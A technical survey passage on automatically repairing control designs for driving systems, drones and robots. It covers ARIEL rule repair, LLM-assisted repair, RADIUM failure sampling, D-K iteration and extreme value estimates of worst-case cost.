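Some designs consist of rules, and there is no gradient to guide a change in their order. *Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2020) covers two industrial driving systems with 204 rules each. The rules determine which function controls the car when, for example, cruise control calls for acceleration and sign recognition calls for braking. One system failed four of its nine test scenarios, and the other failed two of seven.

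The program ARIEL repairs the rules by trial and error. It changes a threshold, a comparison or an arithmetic operation, or moves a rule up or down the order. It is more likely to change rules that were active when a failure occurred, especially a severe one. In one case, a car followed a faster car past a speed limit sign because the cruise control rule came before the sign recognition rule. ARIEL swapped the two rules and made sign recognition take over earlier.

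Running all the tests once takes 20 to 30 minutes, so ARIEL can try only a few dozen changes. It keeps a small archive of partial repairs. A new repair replaces an old one if it does at least as well on every requirement and better on at least one. Repairs that are better on different requirements can all stay while there is room, so a change that fixes one failure can be kept until ARIEL combines it with a fix for another. If eight attempts in a row bring no improvement, ARIEL empties the archive and starts again from the original rules.

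ARIEL made both systems pass every test in all 20 runs, after an average of five hours for the first and eleven for the second. The best alternative made several random changes at once but kept no archive. It succeeded within 16 hours in 12 of 20 runs on the first system and 5 of 20 on the second.

ARIEL stops when the rules pass the given tests and does not look for new failures. This is risky because a repair can pass the tests without correcting the fault. In *Hype Meets Reality*, Irshad, Valle and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with FlowRepair, a similar tool for control logic drawn as a diagram of states and transitions. They ran it on 19 faulty models of pacemakers, fridges, doors and elevators. FlowRepair found repairs that passed the tests for 18 models, but an engineer judged repairs correct for only 16. For one door controller, it produced an average of 13.4 passing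 repairs per run, none of them correct.

Irshad and colleagues then replaced 10 of FlowRepair's 15 hand-written types of change with a language model. Each of the three language models they tried, including GPT-5.5, correctly repaired only 4 of the 19 faulty models, and the prompt contained an example of one of these repairs. But the language model received only the text of one state or transition and a list of variables, with no simulation results from its earlier repairs. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about language models that do receive counterexamples. GPT-5.5 did repair one pacemaker that FlowRepair could not, by replacing a fixed number with the correct formula.

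*Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) shows the value of such feedback. In it, language models directly edit the weights of a neural network that steers a tractor. Ten agents each proposed one repair from a recording of the failure, without any simulation. All ten named the same cause, a delay between the steering command and the movement of the wheels, but only two of the repairs worked, and three made the steering worse.

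With feedback from simulation, two language models each repaired the trained network and also wrote a working controller into a network whose weights were all zero. Three of these four controllers completed every unseen test path, and the fourth failed on 1 of 512. A conventional search with the same number of evaluations could repair the trained network but never produced a working controller when starting from all-zero weights.

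Several recent systems return more than a score to the language model:

- *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (2026) applies the CEGIS pattern to code that guides a planning program. It stops testing at the first violation and gives the language model the exact state where the code went wrong, along with the values computed there. The code does not control a physical machine.
- *Test-Driven Agentic Framework for Reliable Robot Controller* (2026) uses the diagnosis from a set of tests to revise either the robot's code or the prompt that produced it.
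- *INPROVF* (2025) has a formal checker, which can establish that a proposed repair leaves the robot's task impossible to guarantee. It works out how the environment could defeat the robot and explains this to the language model in ordinary language.

Even with feedback, a useful revision can be followed by a worse one, as *Code to Control* (2026) reports for controllers that language models wrote for video games and other simulated tasks. The loop therefore has to save the best controller so far, much as ARIEL saves its partial repairs.

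A repair may also cause problems in situations the system handled well before. *FixDrive* (2025) generates repairs for Apollo, an open-source driving system, from traffic violations and near misses. Its evaluation applied all 22 repairs in eight common driving scenarios, including overtaking, changing lanes and yielding to pedestrians, and recorded accidents and how often the car completed its route.

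### When the search finds nothing

A search that finds no failures does not prove that none exist, and the chance that it missed one can be high. Suppose a gradient search finds the only remaining failure if it starts within a particular 5% of the disturbance range, and misses it otherwise. The probability that ten searches from random starting points all miss it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. It takes 59 searches to bring this probability below 5%. If the region covers only 0.1% of the range, it takes almost 3,000.

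These numbers don't show how often the design will fail in use. The 299 clean runs in the first section were evidence for a failure rate below 1% because the tester drew them from the distribution expected in use. A falsifier chooses unusual disturbances, so the share of its runs that fail doesn't estimate that rate. To estimate it, the designer needs a separate random sample, or a method that draws many failures at once and corrects for how it chose them.

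A clean result also depends on the choice of falsifier. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) used a language model to propose the disturbances. On 14 of 21 standard test problems, the model needed fewer simulations on average to find a failure than existing tools. With a fixed number of simulations, one falsifier could therefore miss a failure that another would find.

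## Repairing a design against a sampled population of failures

A falsifier that returns only the worst disturbance it can find can mislead the designer about how the design usually fails. With θ = 35 m, the braking car from the first section stopped 7 m too late in one failure and 28 m too late in another. Suppose the conditions for the milder failure are 100 times as common as those for the worse one. If the designer repairs the worse failure by setting θ to 63 m, the car brakes early on every drive because of conditions it rarely meets. Setting θ to 42 m repairs only the more likely failure and leaves the worse one in place.

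*RADIUM* (Dawson, Parashar and Fan, 2024) replaces the single counterexample with a random sample of failures. More likely and more harmful disturbances appear in the sample more often. It also samples repaired designs instead of computing a single best one. It extends *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (Dawson and Fan, 2023), which tested an earlier version of the method on systems without cameras in the control loop.

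### Weighing likelihood against severity

RADIUM samples disturbances for a given design θ with the probability density

p(φ | θ) ∝ p₀(φ) × e^(−[J* − J(θ, φ)]₊).

The sign ∝ means the two sides are equal up to a constant factor, which the sampler does not need. The factor p₀(φ), called the *prior*, is the density of φ in ordinary use. It keeps the sampler away from disturbances that rarely occur. The exponential factor depends on how the cost compares with the failure threshold J*.

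The bracket [x]₊ equals x when x is positive and eˣ − 1 when x is negative, so it never falls below −1. The weight of a passing run shrinks exponentially with the distance between its cost and the threshold, while the weight of a failing run lies between 1 and e (about 2.72), however severe the failure.

For the braking car, let the cost be −ρ in metres and the threshold zero. At θ = 35, the dry road with quick brakes passes by 8.3 m and gets a weight of 0.00025. The two failures get weights of 2.716 and 2.718. Severity barely changes the weight, so the milder failure appears in the sample about 100 times as often as the worse one, just as it does on the road. If the sampler had only these two failures to choose from, a sample of ten would include the worse one less than 10% of the time.

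The 2023 version uses p₀(φ) × e^J, which puts no upper limit on the weight of a failure. The 28 m shortfall then outweighs the 7 m shortfall by a factor of e²¹, or 1.3 billion, and the sample would contain almost nothing but the rare failure. If the designer measured the cost in tens of metres, the factor would be about 8. The units of the cost therefore determine how much severity counts relative to likelihood. The 2024 formula largely removes this problem among failures, but only by almost ignoring how severe they are.

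### Staying close to the original design

Given failures φ₁ to φₙ, RADIUM samples repaired designs with the density

p(θ | φ₁, …, φₙ) ∝ p₀(θ; θ₀) × e^(−(1/n) × Σ [J(θ, φᵢ) − J*]₊).

The exponential factor favours designs that keep the cost below the threshold in the sampled cases. Passing a case lowers its term by at most 1, however wide the margin, so wide margins in nine cases can offset only a limited failure in the tenth. The planner in the previous section averaged the costs directly, so it had no such limit.

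The factor p₀(θ; θ₀) is a prior for the design, centred on the original design θ₀. A neural network that already drives a car reasonably well has usually taken a lot of training, and a large change to its weights could undo some of it. If this prior is Gaussian, the most probable design minimizes the average excess cost plus a penalty on the squared distance from θ₀. In the 2023 version, the prior on θ described only which designs were permitted, for example those within a generator's output limits.

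A narrow prior can prevent a repair. Suppose the sample for the braking car contains nine copies of the milder failure and one of the worse failure. With a Gaussian prior centred on 35 m and a standard deviation of 10 m, the most probable design is about 46 m. This fixes the milder failure, but in the worse one the car still stops 17 m too late. With a standard deviation of 20 m, the most probable design is just over 63 m, which fixes both.

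Dawson and colleagues describe the goal of repair as finding the design nearest to θ₀ whose average cost is at most J*. As with the earlier planner, the average can be low even when the design fails in some cases.

### Alternating between designs and failures

Because the sampled failures go out of date with each repair, RADIUM alternates between the two formulas:

1. Draw a population of designs and a population of disturbances from their priors.
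2. Sample new designs that handle the current disturbances.
3. Sample new disturbances that cause failures in the new designs.
4. Increase the weight on the cost and return to step 2, until the planned number of rounds is complete.

The algorithm then returns the most probable design in the last population, along with the failures sampled against it. The engineer can examine these failures to find the design's remaining weaknesses.

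In step 3, RADIUM averages over all the current designs, while the 2023 version targets whichever design does best. The populations in the 2023 experiments had 5 or 10 members, and most experiments ran for 50 or 100 rounds.

Unlike the planner in the previous section, the algorithm doesn't keep a list of old counterexamples. If a later repair brings back an earlier failure, the algorithm will detect it only if the sampler finds that failure again, which may not happen with five or ten disturbances in the population.

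Step 4 is called *tempering*. It multiplies both exponents by a number τ that rises over the rounds:

τ = 1 − e^(−α × i/N), in round i of N.

When τ is zero, the cost has no influence and the sampler draws from the prior. With α = 5, the value used in the experiments, τ reaches 0.39 after a tenth of the rounds, 0.92 halfway through and 0.99 at the end. This gradual increase is meant to help when failures form separate clusters. If the cost had full weight from the start, the passing cases between clusters would be so improbable that the sampler might never leave the first cluster it entered. A small initial weight lets it cross between them. However, Dawson and Fan report that they did not need tempering on any of the problems in the 2023 study.

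### Two ways to draw the samples

Both versions of the method use *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, a family of algorithms that sample from a distribution by moving through it step by step. The simplest is *random-walk Metropolis–Hastings*, which adds random noise to the current φ and compares the density at the new point with that at the old one. It always accepts a move to a higher density, and accepts a move to a lower density with a probability equal to the ratio of the new density to the old, so a point half as probable is accepted half the time. In the long run, the sampler visits each region in proportion to its probability. It needs only the cost function's value for each run, so it works with any simulator.

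The *Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm* (MALA) shifts each proposed move in the direction that increases the density fastest, then adds the noise. Its acceptance rule corrects for the shift, so it still samples from the same distribution. MALA usually needs fewer steps when φ has many dimensions, but it requires a differentiable simulator. Without the noise and the acceptance rule, it would be ordinary gradient ascent, which stops at the nearest peak.

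The noise also keeps the final design from settling exactly at its best value. The gradient-based version can therefore switch to ordinary gradient descent for the last few rounds, a step Dawson and Fan call *quenching*. They found that quenching noticeably lowered the final cost without reducing the variety of the predicted failures.

### Predicted failures compared with 100,000 random cases

The 2023 study asked whether the predicted failures give a fair idea of how badly a finished design can do. It used three main problems, each in a small and a large version:

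- A team of robots has to find a set of hiders. The design consists of the searchers' paths, and the disturbances are the hiders' paths.
- A group of drones has to reach a goal in uncertain wind without losing radio contact with each other.
- A power grid has to keep its voltages and generators within their limits when transmission lines fail. The design sets the generators' output and voltage.

Dawson and Fan compared their method with domain randomization and with a gradient search that alternates between improving a population of designs and worsening a population of disturbances. All methods had the same population sizes and total number of samples. Dawson and Fan then compared each finished design's costs under the failures its method predicted with its costs in 100,000 random cases. Useful predictions should produce costs near the highest of those in the random cases.

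On the formation and power-grid problems, the design appeared to handle every failure that domain randomization and the gradient search predicted, but the random cases included a long tail of high costs. An engineer who relied on either method's failure list would have considered the repair finished. On the search problem, the gradient search predicted useful failures, but domain randomization did not. Only the sampling method, both with and without gradients, accurately predicted worst-case performance on all three problems.

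The designs themselves improved less consistently across the problems. In the formation problem, sampling produced much better designs than the other two methods. On the power grid, robustness made the designs from sampling more expensive in good conditions, but very high costs were much rarer. In the search problem, the designs from sampling were slightly better than those from gradient search and no better than those from domain randomization.

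Domain randomization also sometimes achieved a lower average cost. Dawson and Fan attribute this to its easier cases, and suggest repairing the design against a mix of predicted failures and random cases, as their earlier planner did.

The gradient-based sampler converged much faster than the random walk on the search and power-grid problems, and its advantage grew with the number of dimensions. Computing gradients typically made each run take two to three times as long, but the smaller number of runs more than made up for this.

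The study also tested two repaired designs on real robots. In the first test, three searchers followed a path that the method had computed in 41 seconds, and none of the five hiders escaped. In the second, a robot arm had to push a bottle out of the way. The original design knocked the bottle over, but the repaired one moved it safely, even though the simulator treated the bottle as a simple cylinder on a flat surface. These tests show that such repairs can work outside the simulator, but they don't measure how often.

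### Camera-guided systems and a model car

RADIUM extends the method to controllers that steer by camera. The gradient then has to pass through the program that renders the camera image. This is difficult when one object hides another, because a tiny movement can abruptly change part of the image. Dawson and colleagues wrote their own simulator and renderer, which use smoothed shapes and derive approximate gradients from the paths of light rays.

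They tested the method in 12 environments, six of them with a camera.

| Task | Environments | Design parameters | Disturbance parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots searching for hiders | 2 | 60 or 120 | 100 or 200 |
| Drones in formation | 2 | 30 or 100 | 1,280 |
| Power grid | 2 | 32 or 98 | 20 or 80 |
| Car overtaking on a highway, with camera | 1 | 64,000 | 20 |
| Car crossing an intersection, with camera | 1 | 64,000 | 30 |
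| Drone avoiding obstacles, with camera | 2 | 84,000 | 12 |
| Robot grasping an object, with camera | 2 | 266,000 | 4 |

For each finished design, the researchers measured the failure rate on 1,000 cases drawn at random from the prior. They repeated each experiment with four random seeds and gave each method that searches for failures the same total number of samples.

In the environments without a camera, methods that used gradients did better than those that didn't, and RADIUM did best in each group. With a camera, the ordinary gradient search lost its advantage over *Learning to Collide*, which looks for failures by trial and error. Dawson and colleagues suspect that the image generator's gradients were unreliable. Both versions of RADIUM still achieved low failure rates, and the gradient-based version did better on some tasks. Dawson and colleagues attribute this to its acceptance rule,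 which can reject a large step caused by a bad gradient.

A lower failure rate isn't always enough, because a controller can become safer by doing less of its task, as the braking car with θ = 200 m did. In the highway example, the task was to overtake two other vehicles, but the repaired controller drove less aggressively and avoided the risky manoeuvre. Whether this counts as a repair depends on how heavily the cost function penalizes the car for staying behind.

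The researchers also transferred a highway controller to a physical one-tenth-scale car. The controller's neural network accelerated and steered using images from a depth camera, while other parts of the controller followed a planned path and tried to avoid hitting the car in front. All the failures used for the repair came from simulation.

| Controller | Failures in simulation (1,000 cases) | Failures on the model car (20 cases) |
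|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.4% | 25% |
| Repaired | 0.6% | 5% |

On the model car, failures fell from five to one, the reported fivefold improvement, but 20 runs leave its true size very uncertain. The original controller also failed much more often on the real car than in simulation. If its true failure rate had been 4.4%, the chance of five or more failures in 20 runs would have been about 0.15%. The simulator therefore probably underestimated the danger, although it predicted failures that occurred on the real car and helped to repair them.

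### How far the theory supports the method

Dawson and Fan support the gradient-based sampler with a theorem about its speed. It assumes that the slope of the cost changes by at most L per unit of distance, and that the logarithm of the prior curves downwards by at least m outside a ball of radius R. If m is greater than L, the theorem states that the number of steps in each round grows roughly as

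d² × ln(1/ε),

where d is the number of dimensions and ε is the permitted error in the sampled distribution. The 2024 paper includes nearly the same theorem.

The condition m > L requires the prior to curve more strongly than the cost. A Gaussian prior has the same curvature everywhere, so R is zero. Adding a cost that always curves less leaves a log density that curves downwards everywhere, so it has a single peak. The sampler is then provably fast, but there are no separate clusters of failures to discover, and an ordinary gradient search would also find the peak.

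A prior that is flat in the middle, such as a smoothed uniform distribution, allows several peaks. But R is then greater than zero, and the number of steps can become enormous. The theorem relies on a bound from Ma, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Sampling Can Be Faster Than Optimization*, and the version in the appendix of the 2023 paper contains the factor

e^(40 × L × R²).

The main text leaves out this factor, which is 55 when LR² is 0.1 but more than 10¹⁷ when LR² is 1. The factor can also grow with the number of dimensions, d. If a uniform prior extends one unit to either side of its centre in every dimension, the corners of its range are √d away from the centre, so R² is at least d. The factor is then exponential in d, and the d² in the theorem is a poor guide to the running time. Ma and colleagues state that their bound is polynomial in d only if LR² grows no faster than the logarithm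 of d.

The appendix also uses L for the cost alone, whereas Ma and colleagues define it for the whole log density, including the prior. As a result, the bound uses L/(m − L) as a condition number. This ratio falls below 1 whenever m is more than twice L, but a condition number must be at least 1.

The bound is only an upper limit, so these problems do not show that the sampler is slow. The sampler worked well in the experiments, even where the assumptions were hard to check. Dawson and Fan acknowledge that it is difficult in general to verify that the cost is smooth, and that this assumption fails when rigid objects collide.

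Ma and colleagues also explain why sampling can be easier than finding the worst case. They construct functions whose minimum lies in one of exponentially many small pockets. Any method that examines only values and derivatives at individual points may have to try a large share of the pockets to find the minimum. A sampler can skip a pocket that holds little probability and still be accurate, so one with a permitted error of 1% can miss every failure in a region that holds less than 1% of the sampled distribution.

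Dawson and colleagues also give a theorem about the whole loop when the population is one design and one disturbance. It provides a formula for the distribution of the resulting designs, and under that distribution, designs that avoid failure are more likely than they were under the prior. The proof treats the loop as *Gibbs sampling*, which draws two quantities from a joint distribution by repeatedly resampling each one given the other. This requires a single joint distribution that fits both of RADIUM's formulas.

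In general, no such distribution exists. In the crosswind example from the previous section, the cost is high when the drone's tilt does not match the wind. The failure formula therefore favours winds that do not match the tilt, while the repair formula favours tilts that match the wind, and no joint distribution can do both. The two formulas are compatible only if the cost is the sum of a design term and a disturbance term, in which case no disturbance would be worse for one design than for another. The loop may still settle into a stable distribution, but the proof does not establish which one, so the evidence that the loop produces safer designs comes from the experiments.

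### Where the distribution of disturbances comes from

The method also requires the designer to know p₀(φ). For the power grid problem, Dawson and Fan gave each transmission line a 5% chance of failing, so an average case on the larger grid has four of its 80 lines down. In the search problem, they gave the hiders' paths a uniform distribution, although a real hider would choose a path deliberately. If p₀ gives a common condition too little weight, the sampler will rarely return it, and random test cases drawn from the same p₀ will not reveal the mistake. Dawson and Fan suggest, as future work, designing for a range of possible distributions.

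Another approach is to learn the distribution from failures that have actually happened, though there may be only a few. In *Rare event modeling with self-regularized normalizing flows*, Dawson, Li and colleagues (2025) use a *normalizing flow*, a neural network that turns simple random numbers into samples from a complicated distribution. They train it on plentiful data from normal operation and on five random resamples of the failure data, each with its own label, then find the label that best fits all the failure data together. The shared network and the resampling keep the model from memorizing individual failures.

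In one test, using data from a single failed drone flight and ten normal flights, the model described a second failed flight better than the alternatives did. The researchers also studied the collapse of Southwest Airlines' schedule in December 2022. The model inferred a growing shortage of aircraft in Las Vegas, Dallas and Phoenix over the first four days. Las Vegas and Phoenix had no severe weather, but nearly half of the aircraft bound for them passed through Denver or Chicago, where the weather was severe.

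The researchers hope to use the learned distribution to test new schedules and recovery plans. It could then supply the disturbances for a repair loop, if future failures resemble the few in the data. The method itself does not repair the design or estimate how often failures occur.

### Faster samplers and a planner that uses them

Running a Markov chain for every new design or traffic situation takes time. A *diffusion model* is a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic samples through many small corrections. Once trained, it can produce new failures without another search. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes one trained to generate sensor errors that make a car collide at an intersection. In one scenario, 21% of its samples caused a collision, while the cross-entropy method, an older way of sampling, sometimes produced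 no collisions. The work predicts failures but does not repair the car's controller.

*Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025) uses such a model to change how a car crosses an intersection while another vehicle approaches. The car measures that vehicle's position and speed with noisy sensors. The researchers first trained a model that makes 1,000 corrections per sample, then trained a faster one to imitate it in a single correction. This reduced the time to generate 1,000 samples from 25 seconds to 0.28 seconds, which is fast enough to use while driving.

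While the car is far enough from the intersection, the planner generates 200 sequences of sensor errors at each time step and simulates what would happen under each. It keeps the 40 simulations in which the vehicles come closest to each other, and chooses accelerations that keep the car as far as possible from every position the other vehicle reaches in them. Near the intersection, where the model cannot generate new samples, the planner reuses the last ones and takes the most cautious action required by any situation that still looks plausible.

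In 130,000 simulations each, the planner had 11 collisions and the original controller had 29. The planner also failed to reach its destination within the time limit slightly less often, in 85.6% of runs compared with 86.7%, so it did not reduce collisions by waiting longer. Both failure rates are high enough to suggest that the time limit was very tight.

The faster model produced a narrower range of failures. Wang and colleagues measured how much of the variety in a reference set of simulated collisions each model reproduced. This measure fell from 0.90 to 0.20 for vehicles approaching from the north, and it also fell in the other three scenarios. At most 27% of the faster model's samples caused collisions in any scenario.

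The planner changes the car's behaviour in response to predicted failures, but it does not repeat the search as RADIUM does. The diffusion model's samples show how the car would collide under the original controller. Under the new planner, the car drives differently and may fail under other sensor errors, which the model has not learned to generate.

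## Designing against sensitivity to disturbances

A list of failures leaves out the runs that almost failed. *Sensitivity*, how much the cost can change for a given change in the disturbance, helps identify them. If a run passes by a small margin and its sensitivity is high, a small change in the disturbance may cause a failure, even if no search has found one.

The car's braking distance changes by about 25 m per unit of friction at μ = 0.9, and by about 127 m per unit at μ = 0.4. If the car has 2 m to spare in each case, friction can fall by 0.07 on the dry road before the car hits the obstacle, but by only 0.015 on the slippery road. A verifier that reports only margins would not show this difference, because the margin is the same in both cases.

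A limit on sensitivity also lets the designer infer from one test that nearby disturbances would pass. If the cost is −ρ and never changes by more than L per unit of disturbance, a run with margin ρ shows that every disturbance less than ρ/L from the tested one passes. With a fixed delay and L = 127, a run with a margin of 10 m covers every friction value within about 0.08 of the tested one. But if the designer underestimates L, some of those values may fail.

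Only some parameters can reduce sensitivity. Moving the braking point θ adds the same distance to every margin, so it does not change the slope. Halving the car's speed would reduce the slope at μ = 0.4 from 127 to 32 m per unit of μ.

### Measuring and reducing the worst-case gain

Control engineers have used a loop of this kind, called *D-K iteration*, since the 1980s. It alternates between measuring how strongly a feedback system can amplify disturbances and redesigning the controller, K, to reduce that amplification. It works on linear models, in which doubling the disturbance doubles the response.

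The engineer first lists the uncertain parts of the system, such as an actuator that may respond more weakly than modeled, and states how large each error can be. The *structured singular value*, written μ, measures how close errors of that size come to making the system unstable. If μ is 0.5, the errors would have to be twice their stated size to cause instability, while if it is 2, errors half that size are enough. μ varies with frequency, and its peak has to stay at or below 1.

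Doyle (1985), in *Structured Uncertainty in Control System Design*, showed that designers can treat a performance requirement as one more uncertain part of the system in their calculation. They can then use a single number to check whether the system stays stable and keeps its errors small under every permitted combination of disturbances and model errors.

Computing this number exactly is NP-hard, as *Continuous-Time Robust Control for Cancer Treatment Robots* (2024) notes, so engineers work with an upper bound. They rescale the signals that enter and leave each uncertain part, using a set of factors called D. Rescaling does not change how the system behaves, but it does change the gain that a standard calculation gives. Every choice of D gives a valid upper bound, and the lowest is the most useful. The loop then runs as follows:

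1. Hold D fixed and find the controller K with the lowest gain for the rescaled system.
2. Hold K fixed and find the D that gives the lowest bound at each of many frequencies.
3. Stop if the highest bound is at most 1. Otherwise, fit a smooth function of frequency to D and return to step 1.

Each step can be solved on its own. Step 1 is an *H-infinity* problem, a standard control theory problem with a known solution. Step 2 is convex, so any local minimum is also the global one. But the problem is not convex in K and D together, so the loop can stop at a design far from the best.

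Doyle gave a tiny example in which a single number q plays the part of the controller and a single number d that of the scaling. The bound is the largest singular value of the matrix

[ −1  d ]
[ q/d  1 ].

At q = d = 1, the bound is √2, or about 1.41. Changing q or d alone raises it, so the loop stops there. Changing both, to q = 0.25 and d = 0.5, lowers the bound to 1.12, and it approaches 1 as q and d shrink towards zero.

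Keivan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Model-Free μ-Synthesis*, started the same example from q = 72 and d = 85. D-K iteration stopped at q = 72 and d = 8.485 (the paper swaps these two values), where the bound is about 8.5. A search that changed both numbers at once reached the optimum. On larger random systems, the best joint search did better than D-K iteration with 10 state variables (a gain of 17.2 compared with 20.5) and with 20 (16.3 compared with 18.7), but worse with 30 (37.1 compared with 32.5).

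*Some analysable instances of mu-synthesis* (2012) called this way of designing controllers "something of a disappointment" and reported that engineers had largely turned to other approaches. The loop can still produce good designs. Adams, Dahdah and Forbes (2025) used it in *dkpy*, an open-source package, to design a controller for an aircraft that must follow a commanded roll angle with uncertain rudder and aileron actuators. After three rounds the peak was 0.982, just inside the limit. They checked 100 frequencies, so they could have missed a narrow peak between two of them. In simulations with 40 altered actuators, the aircraft's response varied little, but the alterations came from the same uncertainty model used in the design.

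Some recent drone projects use the structured singular value to check a finished controller. *An Active Fault-Tolerant Online Control Allocation Scheme for a Dual-System UAV* (2025) designs the controller without considering faults, then analyses its stability when rotors and control surfaces fail. *Gain-Scheduled Passive Fault-Tolerant Control Design for Dual-System UAV Transition Flight* (2025) reports values above 1 for yaw control at two design points at or near hover, and below 1 at all the others. Designers can use a result like this to identify the flight conditions where the controller needs work.

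### Penalizing variance

A robot that pushes boxes or passes through doorways rarely has a useful linear model. For such systems, Dawson and Fan proposed estimating robustness from simulated runs. Their study of the vehicle in the doorway chooses θ to minimize

average of J + λ × variance of J,

where both terms come from random disturbances. Because a low average can hide failures, the variance term favours designs whose cost stays about the same when conditions change.

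One argument for reducing sensitivity to disturbances comes from Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can lie far above its average. If the average cost is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5, the cost exceeds 3 in at most 5.9% of runs. Halving the standard deviation lowers this limit to 1.5%.

The link to sensitivity is weaker. When the disturbances are independent and the cost has a finite sensitivity L, its variance is at most L² times the variance of the summed disturbances. A low sensitivity therefore guarantees a low variance, but the converse doesn't hold. Dawson and Fan acknowledge that the inequality only suggests a correlation.

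A design with lower variance can also have a worse worst case. Suppose one design has a cost of 10 in one case out of 1,000 and zero in the rest, while another has a cost of 0 or 1 with equal probability. The first design has a lower average cost (0.01 versus 0.5) and a lower variance (0.1 versus 0.25), so it ranks better under the formula for any positive λ, although its worst cost is ten times as high. The variance term also penalizes unusually good runs as much as unusually bad ones.

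The right λ also depends on the units of the cost. Measuring the cost in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its average by 100 but its variance by 10,000.

### Estimating the worst cost from block maxima

After the optimization, Dawson and Fan estimate how bad the finished design can get. They simulate many blocks of random runs, record the highest cost in each block, and fit a curve to these maxima. The method rests on *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in samples. If the maxima of ever larger blocks settle into a stable distribution after rescaling, it must have the form

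G(z) = exp( −[1 + ξ(z − m)/s]^(−1/ξ) ),

where G(z) is the probability that a block's maximum is at most z. The location m and the scale s describe where the maxima lie and how widely they spread.

The *shape parameter* ξ determines whether there is an upper limit. If ξ is negative, no value can exceed m − s/ξ. If ξ is zero or positive, the distribution has no upper limit, and a positive ξ makes very large values more common. With m = 10, s = 1 and ξ = −0.2, the upper limit is 15. With ξ = 0.2, about 3% of blocks exceed 15 and about one in 1,000 exceeds 25.

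The same procedure can estimate sensitivity. The designer draws pairs of disturbances and divides each pair's difference in cost by the distance between the two disturbances. The largest of these slopes in each block then replaces the highest cost. For the braking car with a fixed delay and friction drawn evenly between 0.4 and 0.9, the true limit on the slope is about 127 m per unit of friction. In half of all blocks of 1,000 pairs, the largest slope would be below 122, because both values in a pair are seldom close to 0.4. The fitted curve is meant to correct this underestimate.

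Earlier work assumed that sensitivity has a finite limit. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), for example, fitted only curves with a finite upper end, and *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) still describes that approach. Dawson and Fan estimate the sign of ξ from the data, so their method also works when sensitivity has no finite limit. In that case, it gives a level that the maxima are unlikely to exceed.

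Even a negative ξ does not prove that sensitivity has an upper limit. The theorem applies as block size approaches infinity, but the fit uses only the runs that took place. If one disturbance in ten million causes a disastrous failure, a million random runs have about a 10% chance of including it. If they miss it, the maxima may fit a curve with a reassuring upper limit. Dawson and Fan note that their method needs many samples to capture rare events, and suggest adversarial testing or importance sampling as a remedy.

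Other researchers have applied extreme value theory to related problems:

- *SCORE* (2026) deals with the Lyapunov functions from the second section, which have to decrease along every trajectory. It estimates the function's highest rate of change from samples, as a statistical alternative to proof for systems with many dimensions.
- *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) describes an application to road crashes. The data are the time gaps between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it, and a gap below zero means a crash. The fitted curve gives a crash probability even if the data contain only near misses.
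- *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) brings the theory into the training of a controller. It models how far values exceed a high threshold, which makes use of more of the data than one maximum per block.

### Beacons in a doorway and robots pushing a box

In the doorway problem, Dawson and Fan optimized the six design parameters from the first section, using 512 random disturbances and λ = 0.1. This took just over three and a half minutes on a laptop and improved performance 8.4-fold. The optimizer moved the beacons to the side, which stopped the vehicle's position estimate from drifting. In tests on a real robot, the robot ended about 10 cm from the goal with the original design and within 5 cm with the optimized one.

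They then fitted the curve to the largest errors in the estimated position, using 1,000 blocks of 1,000 runs. The upper confidence value for ξ was positive (0.059), so they could not establish a hard limit. There may not be one, because the simulated noise was Gaussian and could in principle take any value. Instead they reported 0.21 m as the 97% level.

On the fitted curve, a block of 1,000 runs has a 3% chance of containing an error above this level, 0.21 m, which corresponds to about three runs in 100,000. A vehicle that made 100,000 trips would have a 95% chance of exceeding the level at least once. The million simulated runs should contain about 30 such errors, so counting them would have given a similar figure. The curve is more useful for levels that the runs rarely reach, but there the result depends more on the fit.

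The figure also describes the error in the position estimate, not the distance to the doorposts. It supports a claim about collisions only if the doorway is wide enough to allow for both that error and the controller's deviations.

In the other problem, two robots have to push a box to a target position. The 454 design parameters are the weights of a small neural network that plans the robots' paths and the gains of the controller that keeps the robots on those paths. The 13 disturbances include friction, the mass of the box, the target and the robots' starting positions. The optimization took about 46 minutes and improved performance by 44%. The mean squared error was still 0.0964, or a typical error of about 0.3 in mixed metres and radians. The targets were at most 0.5 m away along each axis, so the robots often missed by a wide margin.

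Dawson and Fan used 500 blocks of 1,000 pairs to estimate how strongly the result depends on friction. The upper confidence value for ξ was 0.118, so again they could not establish a hard limit. The 97% level was 0.63 m per unit of friction, or about 6 cm for a change of 0.1. They varied only the friction coefficients, not the mass or the target, so the estimate does not cover how friction affects the push towards a different target.

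To check the fits, they compared the curves with simulated maxima. For the doorway, the data lay between the cautious and optimistic versions of the curve. For the box, the data strayed slightly outside this range in places, but they still concluded from a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that the cautious curve did not underestimate sensitivity. This test can give that result when a curve is cautious over only part of its range, so it doesn't rule out an underestimate elsewhere.

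They also repeated both optimizations without the variance term. In the doorway problem, including the term lowered the average cost as well as the variance, possibly because it smoothed the problem for the optimizer. In the box problem, it had no clear benefit.

In both experiments, certification came last and its results did not change the design. The optimizer used the variance term instead of feedback from certification. This saves a great deal of computation, since the optimizer used 512 disturbances and the doorway certification used a million. But a designer who finds the certified sensitivity too high has to decide how to revise the design, perhaps by raising λ or choosing a different architecture, and then repeat both stages.

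### Putting sensitivity into the objective

When the simulator or the equations supply derivatives, an optimizer can reduce sensitivity directly. *Robust Nonprehensile Object Transport with Quadruped Robots* (2026) does this for a four-legged robot that carries an object without gripping it. The object's properties are uncertain, and it slides if the contact forces leave a certain range. The optimizer chooses the path along which the motion depends least on these properties. It also computes how much the contact forces could vary and keeps all their possible values within the range that prevents sliding.

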